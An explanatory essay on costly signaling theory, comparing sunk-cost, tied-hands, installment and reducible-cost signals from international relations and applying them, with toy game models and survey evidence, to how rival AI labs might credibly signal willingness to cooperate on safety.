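# Tying Hands and Sinking Costs: How Rival AI Labs Signal Willingness to Cooperate on Safety

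## What separates a signal paid for up front from one that makes reneging costly?

A costly signal is an act that informs others about the sender because its cost, incurred now or risked later, would deter some senders. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how buyers and employers judge qualities they cannot see, and international relations scholars later used it to explain how governments convince one another that their threats and promises are sincere. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples), face the same problem. A lab that slows its work for safety loses ground to any rival that does not, so whether restraint is worth offering depends on what the rivals would do in return. Labs cannot observe their rivals' intentions directly and have to infer them from what the rivals do and say. International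 relations theory has long divided the acts that might help into two kinds. A sunk cost signal has an up-front cost that the sender bears whatever it does later, while a tied-hands signal costs the sender something only if it later breaks its word.

Suppose a lab gives $50 million to outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control. The lab pays the full amount up front, and the gift costs it the same whether it later behaves recklessly or well.

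Now suppose the same lab announces that it will stop training any model that crosses a stated danger threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The announcement costs almost nothing when it is made, and it continues to cost nothing if no model reaches the threshold. If a model does reach it and the lab stops, stopping may be very expensive, but that is the cost of keeping the promise rather than a penalty. The lab faces a penalty only if it keeps training after a model crosses the threshold. Customers may then leave, staff may resign, and officials may start drafting rules. Political scientists call this kind of penalty an audience cost, and they call the conduct that triggers it reneging, which means breaking a promise after others have relied on it.

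### Why a rival's word is not enough

Words alone can be a credible signal when both sides want the same thing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, starts from a toy game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to the other, who has to guess the result. Both win a prize if the guess is right, so the first player has no reason to lie and the second can trust the message.

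Rival labs are in a different position because some might profit if others believed something false about them. Game theorists distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy rivals by how they rank the possible outcomes. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives the usual two rankings for states. A state with "stag hunt" preferences would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat it, while a state with "prisoners' dilemma" preferences would rather cheat. Applied to AI, a cooperative lab has the first ranking and would keep to mutual restraint if its rivals did. An opportunist lab has the second and would use its rivals' restraint to get ahead. Signaling theory calls this ranking, which the lab knows but outsiders do not, the sender's type.

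Both types want the rival to slow down, the cooperative lab so that it can slow down too and the opportunist so that it can pull ahead. Both will therefore say "we will if you will", and a rival who hears it learns nothing about which type it faces. This is cheap talk, a statement that a lab loses nothing by making or breaking. The types are pooling when they act alike and separating when they act differently, and the rival can tell them apart only when they separate. Rosenstock applies this to the ethics principles that AI companies publish, arguing that such statements cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They would do so only if the companies that made them reliably behaved differently from the ones that did not.

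A signal can distinguish a cooperative lab from an opportunist if only the cooperative lab would send it. A $50 million donation does this if the cooperative lab would give that much to be believed and the opportunist would not. A promise to follow a stopping rule can also do this, even though no money changes hands, if only the cooperative lab would stake its reputation on keeping it.

### Fearon's two kinds of signal

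*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the practice of tying one's own hands from the hostages that Greek cities exchanged during the Peloponnesian Wars to the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, Schelling asked how the United States could make anyone believe that it would start a nuclear war over an ally's territory and invite its own destruction. His solution was to make it as hard as possible to back down. A government that has made retreat impossible or ruinous no longer needs to persuade anyone that it would choose to fight.

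James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two kinds of signal in a formal model. A state knows how far it would go to defend something that a potential challenger wants, but the challenger can only guess. The state may send either kind of signal before the challenger decides whether to press its claim. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, reproduces the definitions. A sunk cost signal is costly to send but doesn't change the relative value of fighting and giving in. A tied-hands signal raises the cost of backing down if a challenge comes, and otherwise costs nothing.

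Fearon's example of sinking costs is mobilizing troops, which a government pays for whether or not fighting follows. His example of tying hands is a leader's public commitment before a domestic audience. A president who vows on television to defend an ally loses nothing if no attack comes, but faces angry voters if the ally is attacked and the president backs down.

Fearon then asked what happens in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. He found that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then give way when challenged. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

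The first result depends on how a challenger interprets a modest vow. As Yoder explains, leaders who really would fight make the biggest public vows they can, because they don't expect to incur the penalty for breaking them. The challenger therefore infers from a modest vow that the leader is weak. To avoid this, a bluffer has to make an equally big vow and face the full penalty if the challenger presses on, a risk most bluffers would not take.

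The second result follows from when a leader bears the losses from each signal. Mobilization costs money even if the challenger backs down, whereas a leader loses nothing by making a vow that deters the challenger. But a leader who might otherwise have quietly conceded has too much to lose by conceding after making a vow, and if the challenger has misjudged this, the two fight.

Neither result should be applied to other settings without checking the assumptions. Few signals purely sink costs or purely tie hands, as Fearon recognized, and even mobilization does both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that troops at the border cost money whatever happens and also raise the chance of winning a war. When Slantchev included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible in equilibrium. Fearon also found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out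 bluffs in Fearon's model does not seem to rule them out in every real crisis.

Quek traces both kinds of signal to Michael Spence, who in 1976 distinguished "exogenously costly signaling" from the "contingent contract". In the first, a seller does something whose cost varies with the quality of the product, however the buyer responds. Spence's earlier example was education, which he assumed adds nothing to a worker's productivity but takes less effort for workers who are already productive. In the second, the seller offers terms that depend on what the buyer later learns about the product, as with a money-back guarantee. People who speak loosely of "costly" signals often leave out Spence's condition that the cost must vary with quality. An employer can learn something from a degree because it is harder for some students to earn than for others. A donation of fifty million dollars is the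 same sum whichever lab makes it, so it can separate labs only if they differ in how much they miss the money or in how much they gain from being believed.

### Two more kinds of cost

Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in two ways. Sunk costs come before the sender's later conduct and do not depend on it, while tied-hands costs come after it and do. Timing and dependence on conduct can combine in four ways, and the literature had named only two. Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs. The grid below gives an example of each of the four that an AI lab could supply.

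| | The cost falls whatever the lab does later | The cost depends on what the lab does later |
|---|---|---|
| The lab pays up front | Sunk cost: a donation to outside safety researchers | Reducible cost: a deposit with a third party, which returns it if the lab stops at the danger threshold |
| The lab pays later | Installment cost: a binding five-year contract to fund outside audits | Tied hands: a public promise to stop at the danger threshold |

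An installment cost is one that the sender will have to pay later, in one payment or many, whatever the sender does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding the weapons, maintaining them and paying the crews are installment costs. The US Department of Defense puts the total cost of fitting out existing airbases to hold nuclear weapons at $384 million. Quek estimates that keeping the weapons at a single NATO base costs about $260 million a year, so the upkeep soon becomes the larger part of the signal.

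Timing also matters, because a cost is sunk only once it is paid. When Washington announces that it will build a base, it has spent nothing yet, so the ally has only the prospect of future payments. The same goes for a lab that announces a research fund to be spent over several years. If the lab can cancel the remaining payments, their credibility depends on something else, such as a contract or a reputation at stake, so the signal works partly by tying hands.

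A reducible cost is one that the sender pays up front and can partly recover by acting as it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis spends the money at once. If it carries out its threat and goes to war, it gets some of the value back because fewer of its people die, but if it was bluffing, the shelters are wasted. Quek also gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed their bags. In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were the only one of the four kinds that made a threat more believable even when the cost was low.

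Most real acts fall into more than one cell, so the useful question is how much of an act's cost falls in each. President Kennedy's naval blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis involved a public commitment and the prospect of months of patrols. In the same speech, Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the base at Guantanamo, which would have made a war less costly to fight. A lab's safety program can also be mixed. Salaries already paid are sunk costs, future lease payments are installments, and a chief executive who has boasted of the program in public would lose a little reputation by dropping it.

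### From threats to reassurance

Fearon's leaders want to look ready to fight, but a lab that hopes for mutual restraint has to convince its rivals of the opposite. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts the theory to a similar case, looking at how the United States might assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper keeps Fearon's four kinds of cost but reverses the definition of tying hands, so that a tied-hands signal makes it more costly to attack rather than to back down from a conflict. Reducible costs are reversed too. The state with the bomb shelters recovers its outlay by fighting, whereas a state that has put assets in escrow with a neutral party recovers them by holding back.

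Moving from threats to reassurance is easy in theory, but Yoder gives reasons to expect that reassurance is harder. A government that arms itself to prove its resolve gains weapons it can use if its threat was sincere, while one that disarms to prove its good intentions becomes weaker against everyone, including third parties to whom it made no promise. Because honest reassurance tends to leave the sender worse off, some honest senders will send only a weak signal, which a dishonest sender can easily copy. Similarly, an AI lab that slows down to reassure one competitor also falls behind all the others.

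A pure tied-hands signal should avoid this problem, since it penalizes only a sender that reneges. But Yoder argues that pure tied-hands signals are rare in reassurance. A domestic audience may punish a leader for backing down before a foreign rival but not for breaking a promise to that rival. A state that is growing stronger also has every reason to behave well while it is weak and others can still restrain it, so its good conduct now is poor evidence of good conduct later.

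The change of purpose changes the danger in Fearon's second result. A lab that ties its hands to a stopping rule risks having to stop when stopping is a mistake, rather than being dragged into a fight. The threshold may have been badly drawn, or a competitor may have gone past it. Reiter argues that governments fear the equivalent, being pulled into "the wrong war", so much that they avoid tying their hands and make commitments with an exit. Lawyers would probably advise a lab to do the same.

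### From revealing intentions to changing incentives

Sinking costs and tying hands also differ in whether they change the lab's later choices, which matters a great deal for how a rival should respond. A donation leaves those choices as they were, so the rival can learn from it only what sort of lab would give the money. A promise with a penalty attached changes them by making it less attractive to break the promise. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses "signaling" for the first effect and "commitment" for the second. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging becomes impossible or significantly costly.

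Martin's model, made for states that join international institutions, shows how far apart the two effects can be. Suppose that labs rather than states are the players, and that lab A decides whether to join a safety agreement. Lab B then decides whether to slow down in step with A, and if B does, A either keeps to the agreement or reneges. A may be reliable or unreliable, and B does not know which. In invented numbers, let reneging be worth 10 to A, and let keeping the agreement be worth 8 to a reliable A and 3 to an unreliable one. With no penalty both would renege, since 10 is more than 8. (Martin's reliable player is thus weaker-willed than a cooperative lab, which would hold to mutual restraint unprompted.)

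With a penalty of 8, reneging brings in only 2. Both types now keep the agreement, because even the unreliable type prefers the 3 it gets from keeping it. B has learned nothing about A's character, but doesn't need to. Martin calls this a strong commitment.

Institutions seldom have that much power over their members, so let the penalty be 5. Reneging now yields 5, and a reliable A stays honest while an unreliable one cheats. Neither type gives up anything to join, so both join, and B learns nothing about which type A is. B therefore has to rely on its prior estimate, and should cooperate only if the probability that A is reliable exceeds *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is what B gains from cooperation and *d* is what it loses by being cheated. If being cheated hurts B twice as much as cooperation helps, that probability has to be above two-thirds.

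An entry fee can separate reliable members from unreliable ones. If the penalty stays at 5 and joining requires a fee of 6, a reliable A still comes out ahead by 2, but an unreliable A stays away because it would pay 6 to gain 5. B can then safely cooperate with whoever has paid. A fee below 5 would let unreliable members join too, and a fee above 8 would keep everyone out. In the published version, Martin (2017) adds in *International institutions* that existing members should charge a higher fee to a newcomer that stands to gain a great deal from reneging later.

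A promise can work as a signal without being a commitment, or the reverse. Martin cites Jana von Stein's study of the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII, under which states promise to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that the states that accepted the article would have found compliance easy anyway, and that it did little to constrain them. Article VIII was therefore a signal but hardly a commitment, while the penalty of 8 in the example above was a commitment that signaled nothing. This makes "tied-hands signal" a slightly awkward name, since a promise may inform a rival, restrain the lab that made it, or do both.

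### The four kinds applied to AI

The work that brought this vocabulary into AI policy was *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They took over Quek's four kinds and found examples in AI for each:

- Tying hands covers governments' policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies, and public commitments to test and evaluate models.
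- Sunk costs cover licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs cover sustained verification of AI systems, and tools that account for how data centers use their AI chips.
- Reducible costs cover investments in more interpretable models (models whose inner workings people can follow), help with drafting investment standards, and alternative designs for AI-enabled systems.

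The brief then applies the scheme to military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.

Some of these placements are looser than the definitions they come from. Governments impose licensing requirements, so a company that merely complies has not chosen to send a signal. A requirement also keeps costing companies money while it is in force, which makes much of it an installment cost. Interpretability is a doubtful example of a reducible cost. A lab may well earn back what it spends on understanding its models, because customers pay for models they can trust, but an opportunist lab could do the same. For the cost to be reducible in Quek's sense, recovering it has to depend on the lab doing what it promised. CSET's report does warn that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and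 that not every signal is intentional.

A larger problem is that the brief's general definition of costly signals, taken literally, covers only tied hands. CSET describes them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to make good on its promise or threat. Sunk costs and installment costs fall on the sender whether or not it keeps its word. Reducible costs come closer to fitting, since a lab that reneges forfeits its deposit, but the lab paid that deposit before there was any question of backing down. By this definition the $50 million donation would not count as a costly signal, although it would fall under sunk costs in CSET's own list. Patell and Guest write that costly signals convey information or shape incentives "through the manipulation of different kinds of cost", which fits all four kinds.

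## When can each kind tell a cooperative lab from an opportunist one?

Martin's entry fee kept unreliable members out because, with the penalty in place, membership was worth more to reliable ones. But among AI labs, an opportunist may want its rivals' trust even more than a cooperative lab does, because it plans to abuse that trust. If so, it will outbid the cooperative lab for any signal that money can buy. How much a lab wants to be trusted also depends on how well it would do in an open race without trust.

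### A game with two labs

Lab A sends a signal and lab B has to interpret it. The game has three steps:

1. Lab A, which knows its own type, either signals or stays silent. Its signal is either a sunk cost *s* or a promise of restraint with a penalty *k* for reneging.
2. Lab B sees what A has done and either restrains itself or races. B is suspicious enough to race unless a signal changes its mind.
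3. If B has restrained itself, A keeps its word or reneges. If B races, A races too.

The payoffs below are an illustration, with invented numbers. They show what A earns before it pays for any signal.

| | Cooperative A | Opportunist A |
|---|---|---|
| B restrains itself and A keeps its word | 10 | 10 |
| B restrains itself and A reneges | 5 | 16 |
| Both race openly, Case 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race openly, Case 2 | 3 | 12 |

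The cooperative lab loses by reneging, so it keeps its word even when there is no penalty for breaking it, while the opportunist gains 6 by reneging. The two types differ only in how much they value an open race.

Suppose that B trusts any lab that signals. Write *T* for what a trusted lab earns by keeping its word, *R* for what the opportunist earns by reneging, and *U* for what a lab earns in an open race, with a subscript for its type. A sunk cost separates if

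*R* − *U*ₒ < *s* < *T* − *U*꜀

The left side is the opportunist's gain from being trusted and then cheating, and the right side is the cooperative lab's gain from being trusted and behaving well. The sunk cost must be too high for the opportunist but acceptable to the cooperative lab.

The condition for a penalty looks different because a lab that keeps its word never pays it. Only the opportunist has to be put off, and once it has promised it can either renege, for *R* − *k*, or keep its word, for *T*. It stays silent only if an open race beats both:

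*k* > *R* − *U*ₒ and *U*ₒ > *T*

The second part requires an opportunist that prefers racing openly to honest mutual restraint, and a lab's critics cannot create that preference by raising the penalty.

### Case 1: an open race is bad for both types

Suppose an open race is worth nothing to either type, perhaps because both expect it to end in a disaster that ruins everyone. Being trusted is then worth 10 to the cooperative lab and 16 to the opportunist. No sunk cost can show which type a lab is, because the opportunist would bear up to 16 and the cooperative lab only 10. If B took large gifts as proof of good faith and insisted on one of 12, only opportunists would give it.

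A penalty can protect B here, even though it doesn't reveal A's type. With *k* at 3, reneging still brings the opportunist 13, so it promises and then cheats. With *k* above 6, reneging brings it less than 10, so it keeps its word. Both types then make the promise, and B can safely restrain itself without knowing which one it faces. This is Martin's strong commitment again. But B's safety depends entirely on the penalty. If the prize for cheating later rose from 16 to 20, a penalty of 7 would no longer deter the opportunist, and B still wouldn't know whether A was one.

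### Case 2: the opportunist likes its chances

Now suppose the opportunist would do well in an open race, perhaps because it has more computing power than its rival or worries less about accidents. The race earns the opportunist 12 and the cooperative lab 3. Trust is now worth 4 to the opportunist (16 less 12) but 7 to the cooperative lab (10 less 3).

Any sunk cost between 4 and 7 separates a cooperative lab from an opportunist. If the signal costs 5, the cooperative lab gets a payoff of 5 by sending it and 3 by not sending it, so it sends the signal. The opportunist would get 11 instead of 12, so it doesn't send the signal and races.

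Any penalty above 4 also separates the two labs. With a penalty of 5, the opportunist would earn 11 by promising and reneging, 10 by promising and keeping its word, and 12 by saying nothing, so it makes no promise. The cooperative lab makes the promise, keeps it, and earns the full 10, whereas a sunk cost of 5 would have left it with 5. In Case 1, a penalty of 5 would have been too small, and the opportunist would have promised and reneged.

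Whether an expensive gesture distinguishes the two types therefore depends on which type gains more from being trusted, compared with racing openly. To interpret the gesture, a rival has to estimate how much an opportunist in the same position would have lost without that trust, which can't be inferred from the size of the gesture.

The opportunist in Case 2 is extreme because it would rather race (12) than restrain itself honestly (10). A player with ordinary prisoners' dilemma preferences likes cheating best but still prefers mutual restraint to an open race. Players like the one in Case 2 do appear in models of reassurance, where Yoder reports that the "greediest" states are consistently unwilling to pretend, even when showing their aims provokes damaging opposition. But a penalty alone can never separate an opportunist with the ordinary ranking from a cooperative lab, because that opportunist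 would always rather promise, and keep the promise if necessary, than go without trust.

A sunk cost might still separate the two labs. Suppose an open race earns the cooperative lab 2 and the opportunist 9, and being trusted earns them an extra 8 and 7 respectively. The sunk cost must then fall between 7 and 8, which takes nearly everything the cooperative lab would gain from trust. Now add a promise with a penalty of 4 for breaking it. The opportunist would still break the promise, but doing so would earn it 12 instead of 16, only 3 more than the open race. Any sunk cost between 3 and 8 would then keep it out. The promise could not bind or expose the opportunist on its own, but it lowers the minimum sunk cost needed to expose it from 7 to 3.

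### The same problem between states

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model into a version of this game in the appendices to their paper on American restraint. Fearon's defender wants to convince a challenger that it will fight, whereas their state A wants to convince state B that it will hold back.

A is about to develop AI so powerful that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way over every rival permanently. A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal of size *m*, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by *c*. If B stays at peace, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or doesn't. Exploiting the advantage is worth *V*_D to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. Exploitation is worse for B than war, so B fights if it is sure that A will exploit the advantage.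 Peace without exploitation gives both sides a payoff of zero.

With tied hands, A incurs a penalty *m* only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive A would get *V*_D − *m* from exploiting it and zero from holding back, so it holds back if *m* is at least *V*_D. In that case, both types of A send the signal because B would go to war if A stayed silent, and B stays at peace. If *m* is smaller than *V*_D, this is no longer an equilibrium, because B can foresee that an aggressive A would exploit its advantage despite the penalty.

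Patell and Guest prove that the signal cannot separate the two types. In a separating equilibrium, the aggressive state would have to stay silent and lose *c* in a war. It could avoid the war and get a payoff of at least zero by copying the restrained state, so it copies.

This is Case 1 with different labels, except for the small difference that a cooperative lab loses by reneging while a restrained state is indifferent. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in Case 1 gives a war in which each type loses 10 and a prize of 6 for exploitation. The penalty that protects B is 6 in both games.

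A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to *c*, because being believed only lets it avoid war. An aggressive state would accept up to *c* + *V*_D, because being believed lets it avoid war and also collect the prize. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Incurring the cost also doesn't make exploitation less attractive afterwards.

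Installment costs fail for the same reason, and an aggressive state accepts them to be left in peace. In the model, A avoids them only if B attacks first. Reducible costs work like tied hands because A recovers what it spent only by holding back. They can also keep both types restrained if *m* is at least *V*_D.

Patell and Guest do allow that sunk costs can help indirectly. Voters may resent a leader more for breaking a promise if the leader had spent heavily on it. In the two-lab game, the spending would then work by raising *k*.

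Sunk costs inform a challenger in Fearon's game because the honest sender has more to gain from being believed than the bluffer has. They don't here because the game is reversed, and the dishonest sender has more to gain. In Fearon's game, suppose that a war costs the defender 2 and that it would win half the time. A defender who values the disputed territory at 10 would fight if challenged and expect to come out with 3, so deterring the challenge is worth 7 to it. A defender who values the territory at 3 would expect a loss from fighting, so it would give way and get nothing, and deterrence is worth only 3 to it. A sunk cost between 3 and 7 can therefore keep the bluffer from sending the signal, much as in Case 2.

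In the appendix, Patell and Guest then suppose that an aggressive state also suffers a loss *r* if it leaves its advantage unused, for instance because it fears that B will catch up. A penalty can now separate the types if *r* is at least as large as *c*, so that the aggressive state prefers an early war to leaving its advantage unused. The penalty must also be at least *V*_D + *c*, which is 16 with a war cost of 10 and a prize of 6.

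Sunk costs still fail to separate the types after this change. An aggressive state that has paid a sunk cost goes on to exploit its advantage, so it never suffers *r*, and *r* cannot affect how much it would pay. The example distinguishes two comparisons that Case 2 changed together. A penalty can separate the types if the dishonest type prefers open conflict to keeping its word. A sunk cost can separate them only if the dishonest type gains less from being trusted than the honest type does, which is impossible while war costs both types the same and only one of them wants the prize.

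### From states to companies

Some of this applies equally to AI companies. An opportunist lab has as much reason as an aggressive state to copy an easy gesture, and a cost that cooperative and opportunist labs both bear whatever happens gives neither a reason to behave differently later.

A distrusted state may face preventive war, but the worst a distrusted lab can normally expect from a rival is competition, and labs differ a great deal in how well they would compete. The states' game assumes that distrust is equally bad for both types, which rules out a sunk cost that separates them. The proof no longer applies once open racing can be worth 12 to one lab and 3 to another. The pessimistic result may still hold for a particular pair of labs, but someone would have to show that an open race is about as bad for the opportunist as for the cooperative lab.

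The prize is also less certain. Patell and Guest assume that A will get its decisive advantage, and they doubt that ordinary audience costs could outweigh it. A company that stops cooperating usually stands to gain only a commercial lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list benefits such a lead can bring, including patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and priority access to scarce chips and researchers. They also cite work arguing that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and enter a market with clearer rules. If being first is worth little, *R* is barely above *T* and a modest penalty is enough.

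A state with a decisive advantage might stop caring what other states think of it, but a company with a better product still answers to customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues warn that these pressures appear weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot judge for themselves how safe a complex model is. If a lab gained the kind of power that Patell and Guest have in mind, regulators might no longer be able to constrain it.

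Askell and colleagues expect several factors to favor cooperation, including a large shared loss if everyone defects. But the worse an open race is for an opportunist lab, the more it will give up to be trusted, so a danger that gives every lab a reason to cooperate can also make opportunists harder to spot.

A large enough danger may give even an opportunist lab a sincere reason to cooperate, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and have no hidden types. Each chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. A firm that races while its rival holds back is therefore exposed to the risk it creates.

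Whether the firms race or pace depends on how high that risk is. Suppose, using invented figures, that profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept level with safety research. Pacing together then pays more than racing together once the risk of racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 10 percent a year, the growth that pacing gives up. But for pacing to last, each firm must also have no reason to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium at low risk and only pacing is at high risk. In between, either can persist, with each firm racing or pacing because the other does.

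The model casts some doubt on the idea that a lab is simply cooperative or opportunist, because a firm's behavior in it doesn't depend on character. A profit-seeking firm behaves like a cooperative lab if it thinks disaster is likely and like an opportunist if it thinks disaster is remote. Both firms in the model know the risk and agree on it. Real labs don't, so a signal that separates cooperative labs from opportunist ones may reveal as much to a rival about a lab's beliefs as about its goals.

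Fudenberg and Koh also describe a penalty that doesn't depend on public outrage. If one firm breaks away, the other can go back to racing, and that prospect can deter both from breaking away. State A faces no such threat once it has its decisive advantage, because B can no longer respond. The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. When internal models become visible only after a delay, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the two-lab game, this secrecy raises *R*, and so raises the penalty B needs to be safe.

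### How a costly gesture can build trust

Patell and Guest's result seems to contradict an older theory in which states build trust through gestures whose costs they cannot recover. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd had in mind Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

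Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a worked version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two players meet twice, and neither knows the other's type. At each meeting, both decide simultaneously whether to cooperate. The table gives their payoffs for one meeting, with labs in place of states.

| | Both restrain themselves | It races, rival restrains itself | It restrains itself, rival races | Both race |
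|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative lab | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Opportunist lab | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by a weight *w*, which sets how much is at stake. Restraint in the first meeting is the signal. It resembles a sunk cost because the lab has already taken any loss from it when the second meeting begins.

Let *t* be the chance that the rival is cooperative, and suppose that cooperative labs restrain themselves in the first meeting while opportunists race. Restraint lowers an opportunist's payoff by *w* whatever its rival does, since it gets 1 instead of 2 against a restrained rival and −1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Restraint raises a cooperative lab's payoff against another cooperative lab and lowers it only against an opportunist, so its expected loss is *w*(1 − 2*t*). Being trusted in the second meeting is worth 2*t* to both kinds, because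 a cooperative lab gets 2 by restraining itself alongside a trusting rival and an opportunist gets 2 by exploiting one.

The gesture therefore separates the types if *w* is above 2*t* and *w*(1 − 2*t*) is below 2*t*. If each lab gives the other a one-in-four chance of being cooperative, the first meeting must matter more than half as much as the second, but less than the second does. If the first meeting matters too little, the opportunist makes the gesture too, so that it can cheat later, and if it matters too much, the cooperative lab finds the gesture too risky.

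Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable gesture, however suspicious they are initially. That holds with these payoffs, but the range of suitable gestures narrows quickly as trust falls. When the chance that the other lab is cooperative is one in ten, *w* has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. A lab that misjudged the stakes even slightly would either make a gesture that proved nothing or be too afraid to make one.

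Kydd's answer differs from Patell and Guest's because in Kydd's model the opportunist already has something to exploit. Both types run the same risk of being cheated, as Yoder and Haynes point out, but only the opportunist gives up a chance to cheat. The opportunist therefore loses more by making the same gesture, which is the condition Spence set for a signal. In Patell and Guest's game, both types lose the same amount by signaling, and A has nothing to exploit until B has decided whether to trust it, so an aggressive state gives up nothing by behaving well until then.

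The size of the later prize also matters. If exploiting a restrained rival is worth 6 to the opportunist instead of 2, in both meetings, the window at a one-in-four chance narrows to between 0.75 and 1. At a one-in-ten chance the window closes, because the opportunist will now take larger risks to be trusted than the cooperative lab will, which violates Kydd's condition.

For AI labs, this means the timing of the temptation matters. A lab that could pass its rivals this year and holds back gives up something an opportunist would hate to lose. But if the lab expects its great opportunity only with a later model, an opportunist in its place could hold back this year just as willingly, so a rival should treat the lab's good behavior more as Patell and Guest would than as Kydd would.

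## What do studies of states and experimental games show about the two kinds?

Every model so far assumes that the receiver of a signal works out which type of sender would have sent it, but real people may not. Political scientists have tested this assumption by asking survey respondents about invented crises and by counting how real crises ended. Most of this work is about military threats, with much less on promises of restraint.

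### Experiments that isolate one kind of cost

Real crises mix different kinds of cost, so Quek wrote fictional crises that each contained only one. In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each also read that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives their average ratings.

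| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that all four kinds can make a threat more credible when the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. A high installment cost raised the rating by only 0.35 over a costless threat, a gap that chance would produce about one time in seven. Quek suggests that people discount future payments or doubt that the sender will make them.

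Small sunk costs, installments and penalties added no credibility. Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they may have read a small cost as a sign of weakness, like the modest vow in Fearon's model. Small reducible costs did add credibility, perhaps because X could get its money back by carrying out its threat.

A threat with no cost sends the same signal whatever the kind of cost, yet the average ratings for these threats range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the one between the costless and the most costly tied-hands threat, so the wording probably affected the ratings. The experiment can therefore show how belief responds as one kind of cost rises, but it is weak evidence about which kind works best.

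In an earlier study from 2016, Quek had people play a signaling game for money, online and in a laboratory at MIT. The payoffs gave resolved senders a reason to sink a small cost and unresolved senders a reason not to, so a calculating receiver could tell them apart. Senders partly behaved as the theory predicts, and those assigned high resolve sank the cost more often. Receivers, however, gave way equally often whether or not the sender had sunk the cost, and about half of them gave way to a threat that had cost nothing.

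Survey experiments by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave the theory more support, as both sinking costs and tying hands made threats more credible. The results may differ from those of the games because survey participants had less to infer. They read a description of the signal and were asked directly whether the threat was believable, while a player in a game has to notice the cost and then work out who would have been willing to bear it.

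### What happened when states sent signals

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) compared two ways a nuclear power can show that it will defend another country: a formal alliance, which ties its hands, and nuclear weapons stationed on that country's territory, which cost money whatever happens. Using data on such deployments from 1950 to 2000, they found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power did a good deal to deter attack, while stationed weapons added no further deterrence. As they explained on an LSE blog in 2014, many countries that hosted weapons were never attacked, but neither were many that hosted none.

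Two things weaken this as evidence that tying hands works better than sinking costs. First, Fuhrmann and Sechser also found that alliances with nuclear powers deterred attacks far better than ordinary alliances did. Both kinds of alliance rest on a public promise, so the promise alone cannot explain the difference, and much of the effect presumably comes from the arsenal behind it. Second, nuclear powers may tend to station weapons with the allies in most danger. Without the weapons, those allies would be attacked more often than others, so a real benefit might not show up in the averages.

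In *Strength in Signals*, a master's thesis, Abigail Post (2014) studied shows of force that accompany a threat. Post sorted them into land, naval and air operations and estimated how much each type sank costs and tied hands. Larger sunk costs made no difference to how crises ended, but targets complied more often when a show of force tied hands to some degree.

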